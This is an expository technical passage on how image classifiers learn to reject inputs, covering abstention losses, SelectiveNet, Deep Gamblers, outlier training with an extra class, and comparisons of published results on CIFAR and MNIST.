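α < (1 − r) × [−ln(p / (1 − r))]

Suppose r is 0.1. If the labeled class has a probability of 0.05, the right side is 0.9 × ln 18, or about 2.60. If it has a probability of 0.80, the right side is 0.9 × ln 1.125, or about 0.11. With α = 1, training pushes the first example toward rejection and the second away from it.

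The loss also determines how much probability training pushes toward rejection. Let c be the cross-entropy in the square brackets. For a fixed c, the loss is lowest at r = 1 − α/c if c is greater than α, and at r = 0 otherwise. At α = 1, c is greater than α when the labeled class gets less than about 37% of the probability not assigned to rejection. The first example has c = 2.89, so its best rejection probability is 0.65 at α = 1 and 0.31 at α = 2.

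This calculation uses the label, which the network won't have after it is deployed. So it has to learn which features of an input are associated with a high loss, and reject new inputs that have them.

Rejected examples still affect the rest of the network. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that the loss never pushes the labeled class's score down, even when r is high. A network can therefore reject an example early in training and classify it correctly later.

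An untrained network has high cross-entropy on every input, so if it could reject inputs from the start, it could end up rejecting everything before it learns anything. Thulasidasan and colleagues deal with this in three steps.

1. For the first 20 epochs (passes through the training set), they train without rejection and keep a running average of the right side of the condition above.
2. They then switch rejection on and set α to 1/64 of that average. Almost every example now meets the condition, and the network rejects all but the easiest.
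3. After each further epoch they raise α by a fixed amount until it reaches a chosen final value. As rejection gets more expensive and the network improves, it rejects fewer and fewer examples.

### Smudged images and mislabeled monkeys

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested the method on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training and 8,000 test images. In the first experiment, they added a smudge to 10% of the training images, gave those images random labels, and also smudged 10% of the test images. The network's rejection rate on the training images settled at about 10% between epochs 120 and 150. At the epoch with the best validation results, the test images it rejected were almost exactly the smudged ones. A map of the features behind one rejection showed that the smudge outweighed every other feature, and the network classified the same picture correctly without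 the smudge.

The reject output did little to improve the accuracy-coverage curve, which closely followed that of an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. Thulasidasan and colleagues then deleted the rejected training images and trained an ordinary network on the rest. This network was much more accurate than one trained on all the images.

The ordinary network's accuracy had dropped from over 82% with uncorrupted training data to under 75% with the random labels. A network that stayed at 82% on the clean nine-tenths of the test images and fell to chance, 10%, on the smudged tenth would score about 75%, so the random labels may have lowered accuracy almost entirely on smudged images. A similar experiment with blurred images supports this, since the ordinary network classified only 9.8% of the blurred ones correctly. If so, the retrained network gained mostly by classifying smudged test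 images, which were still readable. The first network rejected them because smudged images had come with random labels in training.

The second experiment showed the same effect with a whole class. Thulasidasan and colleagues randomized the label of every monkey in the training set, leaving about one in ten correct by chance. The network trained on these labels rejected about 80% of the monkeys in the test set and relatively few other images. An ordinary network trained on the same labels spread its answers for monkeys over all ten classes and got about 20% right. Many of its answers had a top probability of at least 0.9, and most of those were wrong, so a confidence threshold would not have filtered them out.

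Rejection was a reasonable response to this training set. When labels are random, the best possible estimate is 10% for every class, and Chow's rule would reject an input with those estimates at any rejection cost below 0.9. But the monkey pictures were fine. To reject 80% of the monkeys and few other animals, the network had to learn what monkeys look like, and maps of its features confirmed that it was responding to the monkeys themselves. With correct labels, it could presumably have used much the same features to classify them as monkeys.

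A rejection from such a network can therefore mean that people labeled this kind of input unreliably, even when the input is clear. A developer who looks through the rejected images would notice that most show monkeys and could have them relabeled. Deleting them as noise would remove a known class from the data, so Thulasidasan and colleagues did not repeat the delete-and-retrain step with the monkeys.

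### How rejection collapses to everything or nothing

The network later stopped rejecting the smudged images. After a cut in the learning rate at epoch 160, it began to memorize the random labels. Memorizing an image's label lowers the image's cross-entropy c, and once c is below α, the best rejection probability is zero. The network then assigns meaningless labels to smudged images again.

Thulasidasan and colleagues argue that for any fixed α, the share of rejected examples tends to either 0 or 1 if training continues long enough. If α is close to zero, the network can bring its loss almost to zero by rejecting everything, so learning stops. Otherwise the scores for the labeled classes keep rising until no example meets the condition for rejection. In their runs with a fixed α, the rejection rate dropped sharply at epochs 60 and 120, when they lowered the learning rate, and performance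 on the validation images got worse.

Raising α gradually keeps the network from learning to reject everything, but the network will still eventually memorize the training data unless the developer stops training first. Thulasidasan and colleagues decide when to stop by watching the loss of the class outputs on a separate validation set. When they use the method to clean data, they assume that this set has correct labels. That may be hard to ensure, because whoever mislabeled the monkeys in the training set may have labeled the validation set too.

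### Three other training methods

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses a target coverage instead of a penalty for rejection. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare two students who must answer five of the ten questions on an exam, where each question covers a different topic. One student studies only the five easiest topics, and the other has to study all ten. They expect the first to do better, and argue that a network trained for 70% coverage can likewise concentrate on the 70% of inputs it will answer.

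Their network has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head chooses a class. The selection head produces a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers if g is high enough. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. The loss for the first two heads, over a batch of examples, is

(sum of g × prediction loss) / (sum of g) + 32 × max(0, target coverage − average g)²

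Suppose four images have prediction losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0, and the target coverage is 75%. If g is 1 for all four, the loss is 0.85. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers the loss to 0.13 and meets the target exactly. Rejecting the third image as well would reduce the average prediction loss to 0.10, but the penalty that keeps the network from rejecting everything would add 32 × 0.25², or 2.0.

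Early in training, a network that is learning to reject has no useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that, without an auxiliary head, it would fit a poorly chosen part of the training set and neglect the rest. The auxiliary head prevents this because its loss covers every example and makes up half of the total loss.

Coverage on new images can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images. A softmax threshold chosen on the training images for the same target did worse, answering 64%, presumably because networks are more confident on their training images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage by choosing the threshold for g on separate images, which need no labels. Changing the target by much requires training another network.

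Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid retraining by treating classification as a bet. The network divides a stake of 1 among the K classes and a reserve r. The part on the correct class pays back o times its amount, the reserve comes back unchanged, and the rest is lost. The loss is

−ln(o × p + r)

The payoff o only makes sense between 1 and K. If o is below 1, even a bet that is sure to win loses money. If o is above K, spreading the stake evenly over all the classes always makes a profit, so holding any of it back is a mistake.

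For a gambler who knows the true probabilities, the best reserve follows from a short calculation. If the top class has probability q and the others share the rest evenly, it is r = o(1 − q)/(o − 1), or the whole stake if q is below 1/o. This is what it gives for ten classes and o = 2.2, Liu and colleagues' best setting for CIFAR-10:

| Probability of the top class | Best reserve r |
|---|---|
| 0.45 or less | 1 |
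| 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

Liu and colleagues reject an input when r is above a threshold, which they can move after training to change the coverage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead gives a fixed rule, which is to answer when o times the highest class probability is greater than r. Under this rule, the ideal gambler in the table answers when q is above 62.5%.

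If the payoff o is too low, a network can learn only to reject, as happened on CIFAR-10 when o was below 6.3. An untrained network picks the right class about 10% of the time, so at such payoffs its bets lose on average, and it can reduce its loss by rejecting inputs before it has learned to classify them. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary loss for the first 100 epochs to get past this stage, much like Thulasidasan and colleagues' warm-up.

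Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also add an extra output, but base its training target on the network's own earlier predictions. Their loss is

−[t × ln p + (1 − t) × ln r]

For each training example, t starts at 1 and then follows a moving average of the probability the network gives the labeled class. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), a later version of the paper, each update adds 99% of the old t to 1% of the latest probability. If the network kept giving an example's label a probability of only 5%, t would fall to about 0.40 after 100 epochs and 0.10 after 300. At t = 0.10, the loss is lowest when the network gives rejection a probability of 90%. But the network can give a label a low probability because the label is wrong or because the example is rare and difficult, and the loss is calculated the same way in both cases.

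The papers from 2019 and 2020 report these error rates on CIFAR-10, all with versions of the same network, VGG-16:

| Method | 100% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax threshold (2019) | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% |
| SelectiveNet (2019) | 6.79% | 4.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers (2019) | 6.12% | 3.49% | 2.19% |
| Self-Adaptive Training (2020) | 6.05% | 3.37% | 1.93% |

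At 90% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training makes a third fewer errors than the ordinary network. But part of that difference exists even at 100% coverage, where the reject output is not used.

### Does the reject output deserve the credit?

Converted to counts on the 10,000 test images, the table's figures show that the ordinary network makes 679 errors when it answers everything and about 260 after rejecting 1,000 images, so rejection removes 419. Rejection removes 415 errors for Deep Gamblers and 431 for Self-Adaptive Training, so most of their advantage comes from making fewer errors to begin with. The ranking may have improved a little too, since Deep Gamblers removes 415 of its 612 errors, a somewhat larger share than 419 of 679. SelectiveNet can't be compared this way because its figure at 100% coverage appears to be the ordinary network's.

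Liu and colleagues suggest that their loss helps because it leads the network to better internal features, in which the classes are easier to separate. Their evidence is plots of the features of two digit classifiers, which fit this explanation but don't test it. They don't credit the reject output itself, noting that the best rejection score for given class probabilities can be calculated without training a network, as in the table of reserves above. An ideal reject output would then contain no information that the class probabilities don't.

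In 2022 Leo Feng and three colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to train a network with one of these methods, ignore its reject output and use the top softmax probability as the confidence score. They found that this worked better than the learned outputs. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the comparison on harder images. They also tested their own method, SYNC, which changes how SelectiveNet trains its selection head. These are the error rates at 50% coverage:

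| Training method | Confidence score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | Learned | 10.4% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| SelectiveNet | Top softmax | 4.2% | 4.5% | 15.4% |
| Deep Gamblers | Learned | 13.5% | 18.9% | 21.8% |
| Deep Gamblers | Top softmax | 4.4% | 6.2% | 14.4% |
| SYNC | Learned | 4.0% | 3.3% | 15.3% |
| SYNC | Top softmax | 3.5% | 5.6% | 15.2% |

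For SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, the softmax score works better than the learned rejection output on all three datasets, often by a wide margin. The learned output of Deep Gamblers helps very little on ImageNet-100, where rejecting half the images lowers the error rate only from 20.8% to 18.9%. Mishra and colleagues saw signs of overfitting in the training curves of Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100.

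Their explanation for SelectiveNet is that its selection head learns which inputs are difficult from differences in the prediction loss on training images. A large network eventually classifies nearly all of those images correctly, including many of a kind it will get wrong in use, so these differences mostly disappear.

SYNC adds a term to the loss that penalizes the squared difference between g and the top softmax probability raised to a power γ. The head can then learn even when the prediction loss is close to zero. On ImageNet-100, SYNC did better than any of the softmax scores at 50% coverage, but SelectiveNet with a softmax score did better at 10% and 20%. A learned reject output can therefore beat the softmax score, even when trained to imitate it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the softmax probabilities are better calibrated during training on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-100, but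 they don't test this separately.

SYNC is also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the learned score's error rate was 6.2% with γ = 0.5, 8.9% with γ = 1 and 12.8% with γ = 2.5. The softmax score was best at γ = 2.5, where the learned score was worst. The CIFAR-100 column above uses a different γ for each score, so the two SYNC figures come from separately trained networks.

These comparisons show that most learned outputs rank inputs badly, but they don't show that the special training improves the classifier, because the softmax scores all come from specially trained networks. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. In one set of results, at a target coverage of 90%, that network had an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 6.6% for Deep Gamblers, 7.1% for SelectiveNet and 7.3% for Self-Adaptive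 Training. Replacing the learned scores with softmax scores lowered the error rate to 6.8% for SelectiveNet and 6.7% for Self-Adaptive Training. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so most of the differences are too small to rank the methods. However, the results don't show the clear gains that the original papers reported on CIFAR-10.

A more accurate classifier isn't always better at rejection. Label smoothing is a common training technique that moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, and it often improves accuracy. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it consistently made rejection worse across a range of large tasks and networks. Label smoothing lowers the highest class score more when the answer is likely to be right than when it is likely to be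 wrong, which makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. An explanation of the gains from learned rejection therefore has to cover how a method ranks its answers by confidence as well as how many it gets right.

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* criticizes softmax-based scores, such as the top softmax probability, because they depend on the overall scale of the raw class scores, and proposes using the gaps between those raw scores instead. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) compares several replacement scores that developers can use with a trained network without retraining it. Developers should accept the extra training for a learned reject output only if it beats the best of these simple scores.

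### Leaving the classifier as it is

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, add a rejector to a finished classifier without changing the classifier. They imagine reweighting the data so that inputs the classifier handles well become more common and inputs it handles badly become rarer, while limiting how far the new distribution can move from the original. If an input's weight falls to a threshold τ or below, the system rejects it. In one version, the weight is

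exp(−L/λ) / Z

L is the expected loss on the input, λ controls how far the distribution can move, and Z makes the average weight equal to 1. Since the true label is unknown, Soen and colleagues estimate L from the classifier's probabilities, after calibrating them with temperature scaling. With the standard loss, this estimate is the entropy of those probabilities.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives 99% to one class for nine inputs out of ten and 50% to each class for the tenth. The entropies are 0.056 and 0.693. With λ = 1, the clear inputs get a weight of about 1.05 and the ambiguous one about 0.55, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects only the ambiguous input. Weight always falls as entropy rises, so this version ranks inputs in the same order as a plain entropy threshold. Soen and colleagues prove that this version reproduces Chow's rule when the probabilities are exact.

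They compared their rejectors at about 80% coverage with three methods that train the classifier and the rejection together, including one that adds a K+1st class. With clean labels, the added rejectors were more accurate on five of six data sets and practically tied on the sixth. On CIFAR-10, the added rejectors raised accuracy from 90.2% to 97.2%, while the best joint method reached 95.5% and the one with the extra class reached 93.7%. The added rejectors were also faster to fit. On MNIST, fitting them for all five splits of the data took about half an hour, while a joint method took over two hours for one split at a single rejection cost.

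When Soen and colleagues gave 25% of the training examples wrong labels, the joint methods were now ahead on four of the six data sets, although some of the margins were tiny. The clearest case was a set of gas-sensor readings, where one joint method reached 98.7% accuracy at 80% coverage and the added rejector reached 97.3%. Training with rejection may help here because the network can put less weight on examples whose labels it can't fit, whereas an added rejector has to work with a classifier that has already learned from the bad labels.

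The monkey experiment is harder for an added rejector. The ordinary network gave many monkeys a high probability for the wrong class, so their entropy was low. Temperature scaling can't lower the confidence for monkeys alone, so the rejector would need a score based on more than the classifier's probabilities to catch those errors.

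## Training an extra class on examples of what to reject

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and similar methods learn to reject from examples of the known classes alone. Developers can also train the network to reject examples from outside the known classes, called an outlier training set. They might train a digit reader on letters and photographs as well as digits. Developers hope the network will then also reject inputs that were not in its training data, such as a Ж or a shoe.

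### Rubbish images and the background class

Bromley and Denker did this in 1993, when they trained a digit reader on "rubbish" images to make it better at rejecting. The "none of the above" output is slightly older. Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, added a constant to the denominator of the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (exp(α) + Σⱼ exp(gⱼ))

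This is Cheng and colleagues' formula with a fixed score of α instead of zero for "none of the above". A training digit has a high loss when its correct class scores below α, so the network learns to give clear digits high scores. But the constant does not lower the scores of shapes missing from the training set.

An extra class trained on outliers goes further, because the network computes the class's score separately for each input. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes this as letting the network find the best α for each input. Researchers often call the extra class a background class, after the one used in object detectors. A detector proposes regions of a picture that might contain an object, and a classifier then labels each region. The background class is for the many regions that show only wall or sky.

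Dhamija and colleagues suspect that standard tests overstate how well the background class works. In the usual photo collections, the backgrounds in the test pictures are much like those in the training pictures. In actual use, a detector can be given an almost unlimited variety of things it should reject, and its developers can collect examples of only a few.

### Two targets for an outlier

The simplest way to use outliers is to label all of them as class K+1 and train as usual. The loss is

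(average of −ln p_y over the known examples) + (average of −ln p_K+1 over the outliers)

Here p_y is the probability of an example's correct class and p_K+1 is the probability of the extra class. After training, the system rejects an input if p_K+1 is at or above a threshold. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) recommend this method partly because it adds no new settings to the loss.

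Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the K original outputs and taught the network to spread its probability evenly when it sees an outlier. Their loss is

(average of −ln p_y over the known examples) + λ × (average of −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ over the outliers)

Suppose a network with the classes 0, 1 and 7 gives a shoe the probabilities 11%, 5% and 84%. The outlier part of the loss is then (2.21 + 3.00 + 0.17)/3, or 1.79. Its minimum is ln 3, or 1.10, when each class gets one third. A network that has learned to minimize this part of the loss will give the shoe a low top probability, so the system can reject it with an ordinary softmax threshold.

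The weight λ controls how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, low enough to leave accuracy on the known classes almost unchanged. They took trained networks, continued training them with outliers for a few more epochs, and tested them on kinds of outlier that they had kept out of training. For each network they set the threshold to catch 95% of the test outliers and counted the known inputs that it rejected by mistake:

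| Known classes | Without outlier training | With outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (10 digits) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These mistakes reduce coverage. To catch 95% of the outliers, the CIFAR-100 network would have to reject almost two thirds of its ordinary inputs without outlier training, and more than a third with it. The method also worked on text. At a threshold that caught 90% of the outliers, a classifier that sorts questions by topic wrongly rejected 43.5% of the questions without outlier training, and 0.8% when trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers.

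Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the outliers on a network with a separate output branch that estimates its confidence. On Tiny ImageNet, the branch did slightly worse than a softmax threshold when trained only on known images, with 66.9% false rejections compared with 64.3%. Training with outliers reduced the branch's false rejections to 20.1%, so the outliers evidently mattered far more than the design of the output.

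### Three ways to rank the same inputs

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what these methods would learn with unlimited data and perfect training. Two quantities describe each input:

- q is the probability that the input belongs to the training distribution and is not an outlier.
- m is the probability of the most likely known class, given that the input does belong.

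An ideal network with an extra class gives that class a probability of 1 − q and divides the remaining q among the known classes. The most likely known class gets q × m, where m is its share of q. A developer can therefore rank inputs either by q, which is 1 minus the probability of the extra class, or by q × m, which is the highest probability of any known class.

With Outlier Exposure there is no extra class, and the 1 − q goes to the known classes in equal parts. The highest probability is then

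qm + (1 − q)/K = q(m − 1/K) + 1/K

These scores can put the same inputs in a different order. Here are two inputs to a classifier with ten classes:

| | q | m | Score q | Score qm | Score q(m − 1/K) + 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Input B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Input A could be the mark between 4 and 9, which is almost certainly a digit. Input B could be an odd shape that may not be a digit, but if it is one, it is an 8. The score q ranks A higher, while the other two scores rank B higher. Ranking by q means rejecting inputs only for novelty, while the other scores also take ambiguity into account.

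If accepting an outlier counts as an error, an answer is right only when the input belongs to a known class and the network picks that class. The chance of this is qm, so Chow's rule would use qm. At a rejection cost of 0.5, it would answer B and reject A.

This only works if outliers are as common in use as in training. Suppose half of the training examples are outliers, and input C has q = 0.99 and m = 0.60. Then qm is 0.59 for C and 0.57 for B, so C ranks higher. If only one input in 1,000 is an outlier in use, q rises to more than 0.999 for both. B then ranks higher, with a score of about 0.95 to C's 0.60. Changing how common outliers are never reverses the order of two inputs when the score is q alone.

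The score from Outlier Exposure differs from qm mainly when there are few classes. With ten classes, an input with q = 1 and m = 0.50 scores 0.50 on both. An input with q = 0.52 and m = 0.95 has a qm of 0.49 but scores 0.54 under Outlier Exposure, so the two scores rank these inputs in opposite orders. Outlier Exposure also cannot distinguish an outlier from a genuine input that fits every class equally well. The ideal output for both spreads probability evenly across the K classes, so the score is 1/K whatever q is.

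These differences were small in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with the same type of network, schedule and outliers, and set each threshold to accept 95% of the known images. Averaged over five combinations of known classes and outlier training sets, an ordinary network accepted 60.8% of the unfamiliar images, Outlier Exposure accepted 19.5%, and an extra class accepted 19.3% to 19.6%, depending on the score. A network with one set of outputs for the known classes and a separate yes-or-no output for q accepted 18.4% to 18.9%. No method was best in every case, but Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend qm, with either the extra class or the separate output, as the safest option for an unknown situation.

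Training one network on both tasks made more difference. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a pair of networks, one to classify and one to detect outliers, accepted 41.9% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 33.1% for a single network that did both. Training on outliers did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 77.2% for the ordinary network, 77.2% with Outlier Exposure and 77.6% with an extra class.

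### Why two studies disagreed about the extra class

Dhamija and colleagues had concluded in 2018 that a background class helps but is generally not enough. In their best-known experiment, a small network learned the ten MNIST digits, with handwritten Latin letters as outliers. They then gave it 10,032 characters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They set the threshold so that the network accepted a fixed share of these characters as digits, and counted how many real digits it still classified correctly:

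| Training method | 0.1% accepted | 1% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, no outliers | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Background class | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| Even spread on outliers | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Objectosphere loss | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

At 1%, the network mistakes about 100 of the Devanagari characters for digits. To make that few mistakes, the ordinary network has to reject nearly all the real digits too, because it gives so many of the Devanagari characters a very high probability.

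The even-spread method is essentially Outlier Exposure, which a different group developed in the same year. The Objectosphere loss adds a condition on the network's features. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features. They measured this by the length of the feature vector, ‖F‖, which averaged 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters in the ordinary network. Their loss exaggerates the difference by adding a penalty, multiplied by a weight, of

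- max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a known example, which pushes its length up to at least ξ
- ‖F‖² for an outlier, which pushes its length toward zero

Their network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features with no added constant, so if all the features are zero, all the scores are zero and every class gets the same probability. After this training, the feature vectors had an average length of 77 for digits and 2 for Devanagari characters. However, most of the gain over the background class came from the even spread of probability. The penalty on length added less than one percentage point at the 1% setting.

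Dhamija and colleagues argue that a background class works poorly because the network has to map all outliers to one region of the feature space, whichever known class they resemble. If the known classes are digits, a letter B that looks much like an 8 has to end up in the same region as an X. If the network is instead trained to assign outliers equal probability across the known classes, the B can share features with the 8 as long as those features are weak.

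Thulasidasan and colleagues disputed this in 2021. They trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100,000 varied web images labeled as the extra class, and compared the results with the published figures for Outlier Exposure. The table shows the known images that each method wrongly rejected when it caught 95% of the outliers:

| Known classes and outliers | Outlier Exposure | Extra class |
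|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN scenes | 12.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN scenes | 57.5% | 9.3% |

The extra class did better on most image tests, sometimes by a wide margin. The results for text were more mixed. In one test, a classifier that labeled movie reviews as positive or negative had to reject descriptions of pictures. It wrongly rejected 70.9% of the reviews with the extra class, compared with 33.0% with Outlier Exposure. When it had to reject restaurant reviews instead, it wrongly rejected almost no movie reviews with the extra class, compared with 11.3% with Outlier Exposure.

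Several differences between the studies help to explain the disagreement. The network in the Devanagari experiment had only two features, which let Dhamija and colleagues plot them on a flat page. That leaves little room for a background region that does not touch any of the ten digits. They also ran an experiment with 1,024 features, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes, half of the object groups in CIFAR-100 as outliers and the other half for testing. When the network accepted 1% of the test outliers, it correctly classified 23.4% of the known images without outlier training, 34.3% with a background class, 35.0% with an even spread and 36.0% with the Objectosphere loss. The gap between the background class and the other two methods had almost disappeared. (Multiplying the softmax score by the length of the feature vector did raise the last figure to 43.3%.)

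The studies also set different standards. Catching 95% of the outliers means accepting 5%, which is much more lenient than accepting 1%. In the Devanagari experiment, the background class was 21 percentage points behind the Objectosphere loss when 1% of outliers were accepted, but only 5 points behind at 10%. Dhamija and colleagues ranked inputs by the highest probability of a known class, while Thulasidasan and colleagues used the probability of the extra class. The handwritten letters used as outliers in one study were also much less varied than the 100,000 web images used in the other.

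The large advantage over Outlier Exposure may also come from comparing against published results instead of retraining both methods under the same conditions. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both the same way, both rejected every LSUN image, whether the known classes were CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The plain extra class therefore looks like a sound choice for a large network with varied outliers. The evidence for it is weaker when the network is very small or the limit on accepted outliers is very strict.

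### The outliers decide what the network catches

When Dhamija and colleagues trained a digit classifier with letters as outliers, it also learned to reject the photographs in CIFAR-10. Training with the photographs as outliers did not help it reject letters. Photographs differ so much from handwritten digits that the network can tell them apart by almost any feature, such as whether the background is plain. Letters also have plain backgrounds, so that feature doesn't separate them from digits. To reject letters, the network has to learn which arrangements of strokes make a digit, and it can then reject photographs too because they lack those arrangements.

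A result from Hendrycks and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their house-number classifier, trained with photographs as outliers, learned to reject emojis and letters from street signs. But the house numbers are small color photographs too, so ordinary photographs are much closer to them than to MNIST digits. The outliers also came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection, and the classifier was already good at rejecting before it was trained on any of them. The two results are compatible if outliers protect best when they resemble the known classes in everything except the features that define those classes.

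Random noise is a poor choice for the same reason. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorized the pattern of the distortion and became no better at detecting anything else. Another approach to novelty rejection estimates how common each input is and rejects the rare ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this ranks inputs in the same order as an ideal detector trained to separate the known data from uniform noise. Learning to tell photographs of cats from static teaches a network very little about photographs of anything else, which helps explain why rejecting rare inputs works badly on images.

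Developers don't seem to need enormous numbers of outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a small fraction of the 80 million images was enough, and Thulasidasan and colleagues used 100,000, or about one in 800. But such collections are hard to check. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it, so Bitterwolf and colleagues used the OpenImages collection for their main tests. Unsorted web images can also include members of the known classes, which the network then learns to reject.

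Another option is to generate outliers close to the known classes. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on points in a plane, where they could see what a network had learned. The two known classes were round clusters centered 20 units apart, and the training outliers lay in a band just outside each cluster. A network that had learned to spread its probability evenly across the two classes on these outliers was still very confident about many points farther away, whereas a network with an extra class for outliers rejected the distant points too.

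This happens because the scores in this kind of network change at a steady rate far from the training data, so one class usually ends up with a much higher score than the others and gets nearly all the probability. An extra class still works if it is the one with the highest score. An even spread requires the scores to stay equal in every direction, which the training does not ensure. When Vernekar and colleagues scattered the outliers over the whole area instead, both methods worked. A developer can cover a square this way, but not the space of all images. They also trained a second network to generate outliers near the clusters, but it left parts of the border uncovered, even with only two dimensions.

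### Near and far outliers

Researchers call an outlier far if it has little in common with the known classes, and near if it comes from a similar task. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both kinds on networks that knew the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had trained with OpenImages as outliers. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each network accepted when it accepted 95% of the known ones:

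| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Outlier Exposure | Extra class, score q | Extra class, score qm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% | 55.2% |

Every method rejected most of the far outliers in the first three rows. CIFAR-100 is closer to CIFAR-10 because its pictures also show animals, vehicles and other everyday things, but in different classes. For example, it has pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has cars and trucks. Outlier training barely helped with these pictures, and ranking by q gave worse results than a network trained without outliers. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and had to reject CIFAR-10, every method did worse than the ordinary network, which accepted 80.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Ranking by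 q accepted 93.9%.

A likely explanation is that q only measures whether an input looks more like the known images than like the training outliers. Both CIFAR collections overlap with 80 Million Tiny Images, so they probably share small quirks of cropping and sharpness, while OpenImages has different ones. A network that uses those quirks to recognize its outliers will score CIFAR-100 pictures as similar to the known images. Multiplying by m helps because many of the new objects don't clearly fit any one of the ten classes.

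An average over several test sets can hide this. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Outlier Exposure reduced the average share of outliers accepted from 53.0% to 15.2%, but that average includes two kinds of artificial noise, all of which the network rejected. Near outliers are often the ones that matter. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one, which could lead to the wrong treatment. Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests showed that rejecting unfamiliar images was still difficult in 2025.

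### When someone searches for what the extra class misses

Outliers in ordinary use don't depend on what the network has learned, but someone can also search deliberately for inputs that it misclassifies. One kind is the adversarial example, an image with small changes that make a network assign it to the wrong class. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, argues that adversarial examples are easy to find because a classifier without a reject category has to divide every possible image among its classes. For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images, and hardly any of them look like digits.

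Roos trained MNIST classifiers with an eleventh "null" class to shrink the regions of input space that they assign to digits. Null images made up half of the training examples and consisted of random noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Accuracy on normal digits stayed at about 99%, slightly below that of a classifier without null training. Roos also created adversarial examples by attacking the classifier without null training, and the best null-trained classifiers put nearly all of them into the null class. But an attacker who can test images on a null-trained classifier has a better chance of finding ones that it fails to reject.

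Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already tried this kind of repeated attack. Their program imitates evolution to create images that people can't recognize but a network labels with high confidence. It changes an image at random, runs it through the network, and keeps it if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image. In one version, a small formula calculates each pixel's brightness or color from its position, which produces regular patterns such as stripes. A network that misread fewer than 1% of real MNIST digits gave these patterns a median confidence of 99.99%.

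Nguyen and colleagues then put the patterns into an extra class for "fooling images", trained a new classifier, and ran the search again on it. They repeated this for 15 rounds. Each classifier learned to reject the earlier patterns, but even at the end, when the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, the search still found new patterns that the latest classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

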